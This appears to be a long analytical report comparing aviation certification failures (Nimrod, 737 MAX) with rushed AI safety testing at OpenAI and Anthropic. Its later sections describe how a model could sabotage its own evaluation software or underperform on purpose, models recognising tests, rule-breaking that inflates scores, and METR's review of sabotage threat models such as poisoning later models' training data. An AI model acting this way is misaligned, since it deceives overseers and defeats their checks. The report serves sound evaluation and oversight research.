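Boeing told the House committee that it had not shared the MCAS documents with the FAA because it did not have to, and the committee accepted that the rules did not require it. When the committee released staff messages mocking the MAX's simulators, Boeing replied that the messages used "provocative language" but that all the simulators worked well. Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, testified that the company had added quality checks in response to Pierson's concerns, but he confirmed that it had not changed the production rate.

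In May 2019 the FAA's acting head acknowledged that Boeing and the agency should have classified MCAS as safety-critical, which would have attracted closer scrutiny. After the committee released preliminary findings, the FAA said in a statement reported by Good Morning America that its processes had "consistently produced safe aircraft designs" but that it welcomed the scrutiny.

The Transportation Department's special committee defended the system more firmly, finding that Boeing and the FAA had followed the certification process and that the process was effective. Every expert the committee asked said the MAX would have been no safer if the FAA had certified it as a new aircraft. Critics had objected to the FAA approving it as a variant of an aircraft first certified in 1967. The committee called delegation "appropriate and effective" and warned against dismantling it. Aviation Week's *FAA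 Certification Needs Tweaks, Not Overhaul, Special Committee Says* reports 29 recommendations, including several on how pilots respond to failures. The committee also asked the FAA and industry to address concerns about undue pressure on representatives.

Sam Graves, the senior Republican on the House committee, called the report an "unbiased, expert review", Ripon Advance reported. The Associated Press' *Group finds aircraft approval process safe, despite Boeing crashes* (2020) said the report's conclusions differed sharply from those of the legislators investigating Boeing. Creedy's *Bouquets and brickbats for Boeing special committee report* (2020) described the anger of victims' families.

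The special committee's report is weak evidence about what went wrong inside Boeing. Its members described their approach as "collaborative, not investigatory" and did not evaluate the aircraft or its software. Boeing's internal emails were outside their remit (MarketBeat, 2020). They could therefore establish that people had followed the procedures, but were unlikely to discover that a representative had kept quiet about a test.

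They also supported their verdict with the safety record of US airlines, whose fatality rate fell from 80.9 per 100 million passengers in 1996 to 0.6 in 2019, or roughly six deaths among about a billion passengers a year. Both MAX crashes happened in the 2019 fiscal year, but the figure excludes all 346 deaths because the airlines were foreign. It is good evidence that American flying was safe, but much weaker evidence about an aircraft that the FAA certified for use around the world.

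The House committee overreached in the other direction when it argued that two crashes of an aircraft that complied with the rules were "clear evidence" that the whole system was fundamentally flawed. One badly flawed aircraft shows that the system can fail, but not how often it does.

The two findings are compatible because Boeing and the FAA could follow the process and still certify an unsafe design. The special committee itself noted that nobody was required to produce a single assessment of the whole aircraft's operating risk, and that communication had sometimes been fragmented. Both groups concluded that assumptions about pilots needed more testing.

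### The 2020 reform law

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Aviation Safety Whistleblower Report* (2021), another Democratic staff report, describes its main provisions. The FAA may not delegate work on safety-critical design features until it has verified the manufacturer's assumptions about human behaviour. It must also approve each representative individually and assign them safety advisers within the agency. Changes to an existing aircraft require an analysis of their combined effect, and manufacturers must adopt formal safety management systems. The law also extended whistleblower protections to manufacturers' staff and set up an expert panel to review Boeing's use of delegation.

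The rule on human assumptions most directly addresses the reaction-time error. If it had applied in 2012, FAA staff would have had to look for evidence behind the four-second figure, but the figure was in their own guidance, so they might have accepted it without much scrutiny.

A year later the Senate committee found that the FAA was behind schedule. It had missed a September 2021 deadline for reviewing its staffing, and had not yet published a proposed rule on safety management systems or run the annual survey of its safety culture. The Transportation Department's inspector general had found only 25 engineers and technical project managers overseeing about 1,500 Boeing engineers who acted for the FAA, about 60 each. The FAA office that oversees Boeing was still investigating undue pressure on those Boeing engineers.

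### What accident inquiries can show

The Nimrod and MAX inquiries studied disasters, and neither examined comparable aircraft that were developed under similar pressure and had no accident. If nine in ten aircraft programmes ran under heavy commercial pressure, investigators would find that pressure in the history of about nine in ten crashes even if it did no harm.

Whistleblowers told the Senate Commerce Committee about pressure at the engine maker GE Aviation and in Boeing's 787 programme, as well as on the MAX, which gives some reason to think that pressure is common. The FAA had grounded the 787 after battery fires, which fits the idea that pressure is harmful, but the committee chose programmes that whistleblowers had complained about. Nobody has compared countdown clocks, discount clauses or survey answers across safe and unsafe aircraft.

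Investigators also know the outcome. After a crash, an engineer's question about a sensor looks like an ignored warning, but at the time it may have been one of hundreds, most of which led nowhere. The House committee received about 600,000 pages of records and naturally quoted the ones that mattered in retrospect.

Documents written before the crashes are less affected by hindsight. The 2013 minutes record a commercial reason for describing MCAS in a certain way, and the 2012 test result existed before anyone knew how important it would become. Such documents can show how pressure affected a decision, but not how often similar pressure leads to bad decisions elsewhere.

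### Comparing aviation with AI assessment

| | Nimrod safety case | 737 MAX certification | Inability argument for an AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Four years | Five years | Much shorter, with new models every few months |
| Standards | Regulations on safety cases, compulsory from 2002 | Detailed federal rules | Mostly thresholds that developers set themselves |
| Who could refuse approval | The ministry, which needed the aircraft | A separate regulator | Usually the developer |
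| Reassuring history | 30 years of flying | 200 million flight hours with the system that MCAS extended | Earlier models, often less than a year old |
| How errors came to light | A fire and an inquiry | Two crashes and an inquiry | Misuse or later testing, if at all |

In both aviation cases, people took reassurance from a good record that no longer fully applied. AI developers run the same risk when they judge a new model partly by its resemblance to an earlier one, as Anthropic did with Opus 5.5.

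The FAA depended on what Boeing chose to disclose. It had legal authority and five years, but it lacked a test result that Boeing had recorded at least six times. An outside AI tester usually has less authority and less time, and may have to rely on the developer's assurances, as METR did with OpenAI. QinetiQ's failure to read the Nimrod reports was a different problem, because the reports were available to it.

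The MCAS redesign is a close parallel for the sixth subclaim, that a test result still holds for the released version. Boeing increased the system's power without repeating its analysis, and a developer that keeps training a model after testing takes a similar risk.

Boeing's goal of avoiding simulator training may be the most useful comparison. A finding that pilots needed no simulator training saved Boeing money, and a finding that a model lacks a dangerous capability can spare a developer the cost and delay of building strong safeguards. A longer testing window would not remove either incentive. The MAX is a weaker guide to the effects of very short windows, since Boeing had years.

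Aviation also differs from AI development in its written standards. Because the FAA had published an assumed pilot reaction time, investigators could compare it with the test pilot's ten seconds and see the discrepancy at once. Outsiders cannot make this comparison for an AI model whose developer has published no threshold. But the FAA's figure also gave the manufacturer and the regulator the same mistaken belief about how quickly pilots would react. AI developers that write their own thresholds may at least make different mistakes from one another.

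The claims being tested also differ. Boeing had to show that its software and the pilots would work together, and when they didn't, aircraft crashed and their recorders preserved the evidence. If AI testers miss a dangerous ability, it may cause no visible harm until someone finds and uses it. Even then, investigators may struggle to prove that the harm wouldn't have happened without the model.

After the second MAX crash, the FAA took three days to ground the aircraft in the United States, and other countries had already grounded it by then. An AI developer could withdraw a model even faster if the model runs only on the developer's own computers. If the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone can keep a copy and nobody can withdraw the model.

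## Press reports of rushed testing in 2024 and 2025

The House committee had Boeing's records, so it could compare what the company's staff knew with what they told the regulator. For AI models released in 2024 and 2025, outsiders have mostly relied on what employees told journalists anonymously and on the companies' replies. The best-documented case is OpenAI's GPT-4o. The company and the employees agree that the final safety tests took about a week, but disagree about whether that was long enough.

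### The week before GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-4o, a model that handles text, images and sound, on 13 May 2024. It was the company's first major opportunity to apply its Preparedness Framework, the rules it had adopted in 2023 for catastrophic risks. The framework rated models low, medium, high or critical on four dangers: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and acting autonomously. OpenAI promised not to release a model rated high until safeguards had brought the rating down to medium.

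In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that testers had squeezed these evaluations into a single week to meet a launch date set by OpenAI's leaders. OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before the testing began. The Post relied on three people who spoke anonymously for fear of retaliation, one of whom said, "We basically failed at the process."

The invitation shows that managers expected a launch, but many employees also expected GPT-4o to pass. A member of the preparedness team, speaking anonymously on its behalf, told the newspaper that he had seen in April that time would be tight. He and the company's leaders, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, agreed that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. This fallback made a bad result less disruptive, so it probably reduced the pressure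 to find a good one.

The team also rehearsed for a few weeks and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. The week therefore covered running the tests but not designing them. The representative said the team had enough time to complete them, but admitted that the timing had been "squeezed" and that the team was rethinking its approach. Lindsey Held, an OpenAI spokesperson, said the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process" but that the launch had been stressful. She said OpenAI would allow more time in future.

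Fortune published a harsher account that October. According to *Before Mira Murati’s surprise exit from OpenAI, staff grumbled its o1 model* (Kahn, Goldman and Hays, 2024), the safety teams had nine days and worked more than 20 hours a day. They pleaded with Murati for more time. She had sometimes delayed earlier launches for them, but this time she said the date could not change. The reporters' sources said OpenAI chose 13 May to draw attention away from Google's developer conference, which was due to open the next day.

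"Nine days" and "a single week" may describe the same period, since the nine days before the Monday launch contained one working week and two weekends. The accounts differ more on whether the team finished. Fortune's source said OpenAI had not fully completed or verified the tests by the launch, and that the judgement that GPT-4o was safe was preliminary. Both accounts could be true if the team ran every test but had not checked all the results.

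OpenAI told Fortune that only its own safety and readiness processes determine when it releases a model. This is hard to reconcile with its preparedness representative's earlier statement to the Post that his team made a fallback plan because the schedule left it so little time.

Unverified results affect subclaim 4, that the tests ran correctly. Nine 20-hour days total 180 hours per person, or four and a half ordinary working weeks, so the team may have lost less working time than the short schedule implies. But tired people are less likely to notice a broken tool in a long transcript.

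The tests are also weak evidence on subclaim 5, elicitation. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes 172 capture-the-flag challenges. The model had ten attempts at each, with up to 30 rounds of tool use per attempt. It solved 19 per cent of the high-school challenges, none of the college ones and 1 per cent of the professional ones. Some attempts failed because the model printed files so large that they filled its context window, the limit on how much text it can take in at once. Another round of elicitation could have added software to shorten long outputs, which might have prevented these failures. But the scores were so low that this probably wouldn't have changed the low rating for cyber risk.

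### One launch date, three sets of checks

The launch date also affected internal review and outside testing. OpenAI had recently created a Safety Advisory Group to review the risk scores and advise its leaders. The preparedness team warned this group that it would have limited time to analyse the results. METR and Apollo Research, another outside organisation that tests AI models, began their work with OpenAI only after the company had released the text version.

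These are the same three kinds of check as in the earlier invented example of a missed capability. With GPT-4o, the deadline shortened the developer's tests and the internal review, and the outside laboratories' findings came too late to affect the first release. The review was short partly because the tests finished late, but a later launch would have allowed more time for both. This is the clearest sign of a common cause in the press reports about GPT-4o.

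In early March, before the launch, OpenAI began giving versions of the model to outside red teamers, people who try to make a model misbehave. More than 100 eventually took part. Much of their work concerned the new voice features, which OpenAI did not release at first.

The follow-up work also gave no reason to think that the rushed tests had missed a serious autonomous ability. METR found no significant increase over GPT-4 in the autonomous abilities it tested. Apollo thought GPT-4o was unlikely to be capable of catastrophic scheming, in which a model deceives its overseers to pursue its own goals. Apollo used basic agents and modest elicitation, so its result is somewhat uncertain.

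Eight days after launching GPT-4o, OpenAI (2024) wrote that it would need to "introduce additional time for safety testing before major launches" as it moved towards its next frontier model. The timing suggests that the company had learned from the GPT-4o launch, though it did not mention any problem with that model.

### The disputed persuasion rating

Most reports of rushed testing end with the launch, so it remains unknown whether more time would have changed the result. The reports about GPT-4o also cover a later analysis of its persuasion rating. In late September 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had released the model despite concerns, which Axios' *OpenAI speeds ahead as it shifts to for-profit* (2024) summarised as the model being undertested and too risky. The Journal also reported that the later analysis had put GPT-4o above OpenAI's own limit for persuasion.

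Kahn and colleagues confirmed parts of the Journal's timeline with several sources of their own, but they attribute the persuasion finding to only one. According to that source, a safety researcher discovered after the launch that GPT-4o seemed to exceed the threshold, and told colleagues that it might be a high risk. Given this cautious wording, the researcher may not have claimed to have settled the question.

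A high rating would have barred the release under OpenAI's rules. OpenAI responded that GPT-4o was medium risk. It acknowledged that tests after the launch produced higher ratings, but said these came from a methodological flaw in those tests and did not reflect the model's actual risk.

OpenAI reached the first result by scoring text and voice separately. For text, it compared GPT-4o's articles and chatbot conversations with articles by professional writers, and measured how much each changed people's opinions on selected political topics. The model was not more persuasive than the human writing overall, but it was in three of twelve cases, which put its text score just into the medium range. Its voice score was low because its audio clips had 78 per cent of the effect of human recordings, and its spoken conversations had 65 per cent of the effect of talking to a person.

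GPT-4o would be a high risk only if its true score were above the medium band. OpenAI's two sets of tests on the model gave results at least a full category apart, so at least one set was badly wrong. If the later tests were flawed, as OpenAI claims, the researcher raised a false alarm. If the first tests were wrong, OpenAI released a model that it should have held back under its own rules.

Public evidence cannot settle this. None of these accounts describes the later tests or the flaw in them. OpenAI's 8 August system card states that GPT-4o's text scored no higher than medium. Either the higher ratings came after that date or OpenAI left them out, perhaps because it already considered them mistaken.

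In OpenAI's favour, it had registered its thresholds before the first tests, so nobody could change them after seeing the scores. But people usually look harder for mistakes in a result they dislike, and the later tests threatened a product already on sale, while the first tests had allowed its launch. OpenAI did not make clear in its reply to Fortune whether it had searched for flaws in the hurried first tests as carefully as in the later ones.

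OpenAI also argued that hundreds of millions of people had used GPT-4o safely since May. This is weak evidence about persuasion, because someone who comes to believe a conspiracy theory after talking to a chatbot may never realise what changed their mind and is unlikely to report it.

If the researcher was right, the error could be in subclaim 2, 4 or 5. Opinions on a few political topics may be a poor proxy for the ability to manipulate people, the hurried team may have made a mistake, or better prompts might have produced more persuasive text. The Journal's report is therefore evidence that a second look gave a different answer, but not that the second answer was correct.

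Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI updated the framework in April 2025 and dropped persuasion from the dangers it addresses, and that some critics objected. Under the new version, the disputed score would no longer have blocked a release.

### The argument over o1

OpenAI's next major model, o1, caused a similar dispute before its launch on 12 September 2024. Kahn and colleagues reported that Sam Altman, the chief executive, pushed for a quick release to impress investors during a funding round. Many of the teams under Murati thought the model was not ready, but their objections were overruled, according to one source. The team that refines models after their main training normally finishes before a launch, but it was still working on o1 in October.

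This is relevant to subclaim 6, that the result holds for the released version. However, the complaints were partly about whether o1 worked consistently as a product, and the source did not identify a specific safety test that anyone skipped or shortened. Zico Kolter and Paul Nakasone, members of the OpenAI board's safety committee, replied that the release had "demonstrated rigorous evaluations". Their endorsement is not independent, because their committee oversaw the process.

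### From six months to a few days

On 11 April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had sharply cut its testing time. According to the summary *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), eight people familiar with the matter said tests had become shorter and less thorough. Windows Central reported that the short deadlines applied to outside groups as well as OpenAI's own staff. Chivers (2025) wrote in *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* that testing time had fallen from months to days.

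The sources compared the new testing schedule with the one for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023 after giving testers six months. TechBriefly (2025) reports that the testers found some of GPT-4's concerning capabilities only after two months, many times longer than OpenAI was now allowing for testing. One person testing o3, which was due for release the following week, called the new schedule "reckless" and "a recipe for disaster".

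The GPT-4 comparison is suggestive, but it probably exaggerates what testers lost. They may have spent some of the six months working out what to look for, and a later team could start with the problems they found. OpenAI told journalists that automated tests had made the process more efficient. Automation helps most when evaluators already know which question to ask, so it addresses complaints about the speed of routine tests better than the worry that a new model might have an unexpected ability. It does little for subclaim 1 if the threat list needs changing.

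The Financial Times also raised a problem with subclaim 6, reporting that OpenAI sometimes tested checkpoints (versions saved during development) and then kept changing the model. According to The Decoder, a former technical employee called this bad practice. OpenAI maintained that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. It could support that claim by rerunning a sample of its tests on the released version, which would take much less time than repeating them all.

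Another complaint concerned elicitation. OpenAI had shown that GPT-4o could solve a certain biological task after fine-tuning, which is further training on selected examples. According to The Decoder, the safety report for the newer o3-mini repeated this result but gave no such result for the newer models. OpenAI replied that no standard requires fine-tuning and that the company follows best practice and documents its methods openly. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* claims more broadly that some researchers thought the company no longer tested rigorously for risks such as biological weapons. The Decoder's claim is easier to check, because anyone can look for the missing result in the published report.

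Within a week, OpenAI had updated its framework and dropped the requirement to test fine-tuned models. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, accused it of "quietly reducing its safety commitments", though Fortune reported that he was happy overall to see an update. The change weakens the case that a lack of time caused the problem, because a longer testing window won't bring back a test the company no longer requires. Commercial pressure may have influenced the policy, but neither Adler's remark nor the missing result shows that it did.

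Johannes Heidecke, who led OpenAI's safety systems, said the company had "a good balance of how fast we move and how thorough we are". In his published reply, he did not dispute that tests now took days.

### Late and missing safety reports

In 2025 critics also complained that companies had released models without the documents that normally describe their safety tests.

| Model | Release | Safety document | Explanation |
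|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | April 2025, about three weeks later | Google called the first release experimental |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | None at launch | OpenAI said it was not a frontier model and needed no separate system card |
| xAI's Grok 4 | July 2025 | August 2025, about six weeks later | xAI's safety adviser, Dan Hendrycks, said the company had tested for dangerous capabilities |

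Google's explanation does not answer the main concern, because people could already use the experimental version, and calling it experimental did not make its capabilities less dangerous. OpenAI's answer is stronger if GPT-4.1 was no more capable than models OpenAI had already tested, but OpenAI made that judgement itself. Hendrycks's statement addressed whether xAI had done the tests, not why it had not yet published the results.

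In 2024, OpenAI published GPT-4o's system card 87 days after launch, a longer delay than for Gemini 2.5 Pro or Grok 4 in 2025, although it had already announced the model's medium risk rating.

When a document comes out late, customers are already using the model while nobody outside the company can check the threats, tasks or scores. This weakens outside review of all six subclaims, but it is not evidence that the developer got any of them wrong. A company may finish its tests on time and take weeks to write them up, or it may still be testing when it launches, and outsiders cannot tell which.

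### How much weight the testimony can bear

Anonymous employees may know things that never appear in a system card. The Washington Post's sources feared retaliation, and Fortune's feared breaking confidentiality agreements, so their anonymity is understandable. But it also prevents readers from judging what each person saw, because "familiar with the matter" could describe a member of the testing team or a colleague who only heard about the tests.

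The number of separate sources is also unknown, because the Post's three, the Financial Times's eight and those who spoke to Fortune may include some of the same people. The many articles that repeated the Financial Times report add no evidence, because they depend on the same eight sources.

People who think a company is reckless have more reason to contact a reporter than colleagues who think it is careful. The Post also quoted critics by name. Jan Leike resigned days after the GPT-4o launch and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", but he had led a separate team working on much more advanced AI. William Saunders, who described a pattern of rushed safety work, had left in February, before the final tests of GPT-4o. Both could speak about the company's culture, but their remarks are not eyewitness evidence of that week in May.

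Press reports can also understate problems, because people with grievances may stay silent to keep their jobs and company spokespeople are paid to defend the company. The most convincing statements come from people speaking against their own side's interests. The preparedness representative had reason to defend the GPT-4o tests, but he called the timing squeezed and said his team had decided not to work that way again. His account and Held's promise of more time are better evidence that the schedule was tight than anonymous complaints are.

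A short testing window does not necessarily produce a wrong result. GPT-4o scored zero on the hardest autonomy tasks, and another month of testing might only have confirmed its rating. Of these reports, only the persuasion dispute involves a possibly mistaken conclusion, and OpenAI disputes that it was mistaken.

Like the accident inquiries, the press reports leave out ordinary cases, because sources have little reason to leak a story about a test that finished on schedule. Accounts from eight people can establish that rushed tests happened at OpenAI, but not how common they were or how often they went wrong.

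## What developers and outside testers have written since 2025

The press reports about OpenAI relied largely on anonymous sources. In February 2026 Anthropic acknowledged time pressure in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, in a short section headed "On evaluation integrity under time pressure". The card also describes who tested the model, who reviewed the results and who approved the release. Outside testers have described their work on the model, including what they could not find out.

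### Using a model to test itself

Anthropic writes that its staff used Opus 4.6 extensively, through the coding tool Claude Code, to debug the software that was testing it, analyse the results and fix problems "under time pressure". Anthropic warns that a misaligned model (one with harmful goals of its own) could interfere with the software that measures its abilities. A model trying to seem weak could, for instance, leave a bug in place.

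Anthropic did not consider this a significant risk for Opus 4.6. It believes its current training methods are unlikely to produce a model with dangerous, coherent goals, and it found no evidence of such goals in this one. It expects the problem to grow as models improve and development timelines stay compressed, because teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand. It says it is developing mitigations but does not describe them.

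The lack of evidence is less reassuring because some of the tests for harmful goals may have run on software that the model had helped to fix. Anthropic does not say which tests the model worked on. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, an essay about the card, criticizes Anthropic for acknowledging this circularity without resolving it. Some of the evidence did come from elsewhere, since the UK's AISI ran its own tests and Anthropic also looked at how the model behaved when staff used it for ordinary work.

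A model can also spoil a test by accident. If it fixes a crash in a grading program but makes the grader too strict, correct answers would fail on every task that uses the program, and a hurried engineer might approve the change without noticing. Anthropic's reasons for accepting the risk concern the model's goals, so they do not cover accidental errors, although its warning about poorly understood code does cover them.

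The model's help may still have made the tests more accurate overall. Broken tools usually make a model look weaker than it is, so a team that repairs more of them in the time available gets closer to measuring its real ability. Anthropic also tried having Claude automatically compare results across its AI research tests. The comparison found grading failures and other faults. It also found that Opus 4.6 had broken the rules in two parts of one test, which can inflate a score, and had sometimes kept editing a working solution until it introduced a bug, which lowers the score. Staff had caught the same rule-breaking in the previous model only by reading transcripts themselves.

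Anthropic judged that these faults did not change its overall picture, partly because it ran each test 30 times and usually reported the best score. Reporting the best score protects against occasional failures but not against a fault that affects all 30 attempts.

### Several teams with one employer

Three Anthropic teams, Bio, Cyber and Takeoff Intel, tested Opus 4.6 and wrote a report, which a separate internal team, Alignment Stress Testing, criticised. Anthropic then consulted outside experts, Takeoff Intel issued a final version, and Alignment Stress Testing commented on that too. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the company's safety policy, made the decision. Anthropic ran every test itself except where the system card names an outside tester.

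Dividing the work this way limits some shared mistakes. If the Cyber team underrates models, the biology tests need not be affected. But Anthropic divides the teams by danger, and all six subclaims of an inability argument about biology concern the same danger, so one team's mistake could affect all of them. The card mentions no second internal team that repeats the Bio team's tests. The internal check is Alignment Stress Testing, which the card describes as reviewing reports. Such a review is more likely to catch weak reasoning than a fault in the testing software.

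For biology, three outside organisations, Deloitte, Signature Science and the biosecurity group SecureBio, helped to develop the virology tasks, and Deloitte designed one of the trials and its marking scheme. For AI research, Anthropic built the tasks, set the pass marks and asked its own employees for the judgement that mattered most. The AI research assessment comes closest to the work of a shared evaluation team. The biology and cyber assessments are better described as the work of several teams that have the same employer and use the same model as an assistant, with the same two people making the final decision. One of those two, the chief executive, is also responsible for the company's commercial success.

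### The survey of 16 employees

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold called AI R&D-4, which a model crosses if it can fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Anthropic judged that Opus 4.6 does not cross it. Anthropic's automated tests gave little support for that judgement, because the model scored above most of the cutoffs below which Anthropic could easily rule out that ability. On one set of research tasks, it scored 0.612, where the cutoff was 0.6.

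In another task, the model had to make low-level code run faster. Its best speed-up was 190-fold with Anthropic's standard scaffold and 427-fold with an experimental one. Anthropic equates a 200-fold speed-up with about 8 hours of human work and a 300-fold one with about 40. A team without time to try the experimental scaffold would have credited the model with about 8 hours of work instead of 40 or more.

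Passing these tests does not show that a model can replace a researcher, since short, well-defined tasks are much easier than a job. Anthropic therefore stopped counting the tests as evidence either way and relied mainly on staff impressions. These included a survey asking 16 members of its technical staff whether the model, with three months of improvements to its tools, was more likely than not to be able to replace an entry-level researcher.

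Eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said it was already possible. Several of the last five had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with that view, so Anthropic contacted all five. It reports that each had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection. The card's summary gives the figure as 0 of 16.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which examines a companion document to the card, objects that this wording somewhat overstates the result and that the follow-up might have pressured the five to change their answers. Anthropic also describes no similar follow-up with the other eleven, so if any of them had misread the question in the opposite direction, nobody would have found out. OpenAI's reply about its persuasion tests raised the same doubt.

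Anthropic expected a model that had crossed the threshold to receive many yes answers across most of the company's technical areas, so the original five yes answers might not have been enough. But it set no number in advance. Earlier surveys concentrated on the heaviest users of its models, while this one included other staff because heavy users may do work that is unusually easy to automate. Anthropic admits that people who use a model less are less able to judge it.

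Anthropic's preliminary look at its own engineers' work is stronger evidence. The model failed at a significant number of real tasks that an entry-level researcher would have found straightforward. The threshold requires full automation, so regular failures on ordinary tasks keep a model below it unless better tools would have prevented them. The 427-fold result is a reason to think better tools might have.

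METR does not think Anthropic's survey of its employees would reliably catch a dangerous new ability, and it believes researchers can still build tests hard enough to show what current models cannot do. If so, Anthropic relied on its employees' opinions partly because it did not yet have harder tests. This makes the assessment more vulnerable to release pressure, since opinions are easier to sway than test scores. Staff can also overestimate a model. In the first weeks that Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview internally, some claims that the model had independently made large research advances did not hold up. Anthropic's card for that model, published in April, still lists an internal survey among its tests of autonomy, along with examples of how the model fell short of the company's research staff.

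### Shorter trials and earlier snapshots

For biological weapons, the relevant threshold was CBRN-4, at which a model would substantially help a state weapons programme with moderate resources. Opus 4.6 had also passed most of the automated tests for this, so Anthropic relied on expert red teaming and on trials in which biologists worked with the model. These take longer than automated tests, so Anthropic ran them on an earlier snapshot with its safety training removed. It used the automated tests to check that this snapshot was about as capable as the released version. This addresses subclaim 6, that the result holds for the released version, better than asserting that the two are alike. Anthropic also tested several snapshots and counted the best score, which makes it less likely that one weak snapshot led testers to miss an ability.

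One trial shows how time can confuse a comparison between models. PhD-level experts used a model to write a detailed laboratory protocol, and graders counted critical failures out of a possible 18. Anthropic gave the groups different amounts of time:

| Model | Time allowed | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 days | 8.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 days | 5.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 days | 6.6 |

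The groups with more time had fewer failures, whichever model they used. Opus 4.6 might be slightly worse at this task than Opus 4.5, or its group might just have needed another day. Anthropic notes that the difference in conditions may explain some of the results, yet it still cites the slightly lower score in its conclusions as part of the evidence that the model falls short of CBRN-4. That conclusion does not depend on the comparison, because Anthropic would stop ruling out the ability only below 1.8 failures, and an extra day would probably not have brought the number down that far from 6.6.

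In earlier rounds, Anthropic treated an average below 4.5 failures as an important warning sign. After further analysis and advice from experts, it lowered the threshold to 1.8, which it considers more representative of the obstacles people would meet in practice. Opus 4.6 was above both thresholds, so the change made no difference to it. But a future model that averaged three failures would no longer trigger the warning.

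Other gaps in the assessment had different causes. Anthropic left out 3 of the 40 challenges in Cybench, citing infrastructure and timing constraints. The omission hardly matters, because the model solved nearly all the others and Anthropic concluded that the test no longer measured progress. Anthropic also says it has a limited understanding of who might build such weapons and what they would need, partly because it cannot access the information. That gap weakens subclaim 1, the choice of threats, and a later launch would not have fixed it.

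### What outside testers could do

Anthropic gave two government bodies, AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), access to the model before release. Apollo Research also had access, and METR reviewed Anthropic's argument about the model after release.

| Tester | Work on Opus 4.6 | Time | Stated limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Cyber abilities; biology red-teaming | A one-week window for each, possibly the same week | None given in the card |
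| AISI | Whether the model sabotages AI safety research | 3 working days, on an early snapshot | Few scenarios; very rare sabotage might not appear; the model may recognise a test |
| Apollo Research | Signs of misalignment | First access on 24 January, a second snapshot on 26 January | No formal assessment, because useful experiments would have taken significant time |
| METR | Review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report | 11 February to 4 March, after release | Non-disclosure agreement; Anthropic could veto publication |

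AISI's testers found no sabotage in their three days of testing. Opus 4.6 mentioned unprompted that it was being tested in 2.3 per cent of interactions, compared with about 11 per cent for two earlier Claude models. When asked directly, it identified a single interaction as a test 45.5 per cent of the time, compared with 15 and 12.5 per cent for the earlier models. Its good behaviour in tests is therefore weaker evidence, because it was better at recognising them but less likely to say so. AISI later confirmed that its conclusions appeared to hold for the final model as well as the early snapshot.

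Apollo likewise found no serious misalignment in its preliminary tests, but the model often said that it was being tested. Apollo thought it could learn little without substantial further experiments, so it declined to give a formal assessment and stated that its work should not count as evidence either way. Anthropic was already correcting its published card on 6 February, 13 days after Apollo first received the model. A tester eager to be useful might have reported finding nothing wrong, which readers would probably have counted as a successful check. Apollo avoided this, but Anthropic released the model without the evidence a longer study might have provided.

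A week was long enough for CAISI to find new vulnerabilities in real software. Its analyses used tens of millions of tokens. If that was the total for the hundreds of cyber challenges it ran, the average budget was far below the 50 million tokens per attempt at which AISI found models still improving. People also worked alongside the model on realistic tasks in CAISI's tests, which may have brought out abilities that a larger automated budget would not have.

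It is unclear from the card whether the launch date set any of these periods. The testers' staffing may have set them instead, and three days may be reasonable for one narrow question. But if the launch date did set them, a later launch could have given Anthropic's staff, AISI and Apollo all more time.

### METR's two reviews

The companion document, Anthropic's sabotage risk report, argues that there is very little risk of Opus 4.6 contributing to a catastrophe through its own harmful actions. METR reviewed the 11 February version, sent Anthropic comments on 25 February, and then examined a revised version dated 3 March. Both times it agreed with the overall conclusion that the risk is "very low but not negligible", but it found several of the supporting subclaims weak.

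The report rests on four general claims. The table compares METR's verdicts in its first review with those in its second *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). METR uses "significant issue" for one that creates real uncertainty about a claim without changing the overall conclusion.

| Anthropic's claim | First review | Second review |
|---|---|---|
| Its training is unlikely to produce dangerous, coherent goals | Mostly agree; significant issues | Agree |
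| Its tests found no evidence of such goals | Agree | Agree |
| The model is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the tests | Uncertain; significant issues | Uncertain; significant issues |
| The model's limited ability to reason secretly and plan makes ambitious harm very difficult | Agree; significant issues | Agree; significant issues |

Anthropic's reasons for letting Opus 4.6 work on its own tests are almost the same as the first two claims in the table. Finding no evidence of harmful goals is reassuring only if the model could not have hidden them, and METR was still uncertain about that after both reviews. It expected models to recognise many of the artificial scenarios and wanted to know how this changes their behaviour. It also pointed to bad behaviour that Anthropic had not caught in its assessment, such as more frequent cheating on METR's own tasks. METR counted 19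 attempts by Opus 4.6 and 5 by Opus 4.5, though it had not checked the two models in the same way.

The weakness affected other parts of the report. Anthropic considers eight ways in which sabotage could lead to catastrophe, and METR found the argument weaker for three of them because they relied on the same assessment of the model's goals. These were slowly undermining safety research, poisoning the training data of later models, and sabotaging government decisions. This is a clear example of several claims depending on one source of evidence, although the source was a set of tests rather than an evaluation team, and METR did not attribute the weakness to a deadline.

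Anthropic told METR privately that an experiment testing whether the model could complete suspicious side tasks unnoticed had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's ability. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability, but slightly more inclined to think that other experiments in the report contained undetected faults. A reviewer who suspects a common cause should react in the same way, although METR did not say what it thought had caused the error.

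METR was confident in the overall conclusion partly because of evidence that Anthropic did not have on launch day. By the time of the reviews, the public had used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident or a dramatic new demonstration of ability, and METR writes that it would otherwise have been less confident. If the same reviewers had worked to a deadline before release, they might have agreed less firmly.

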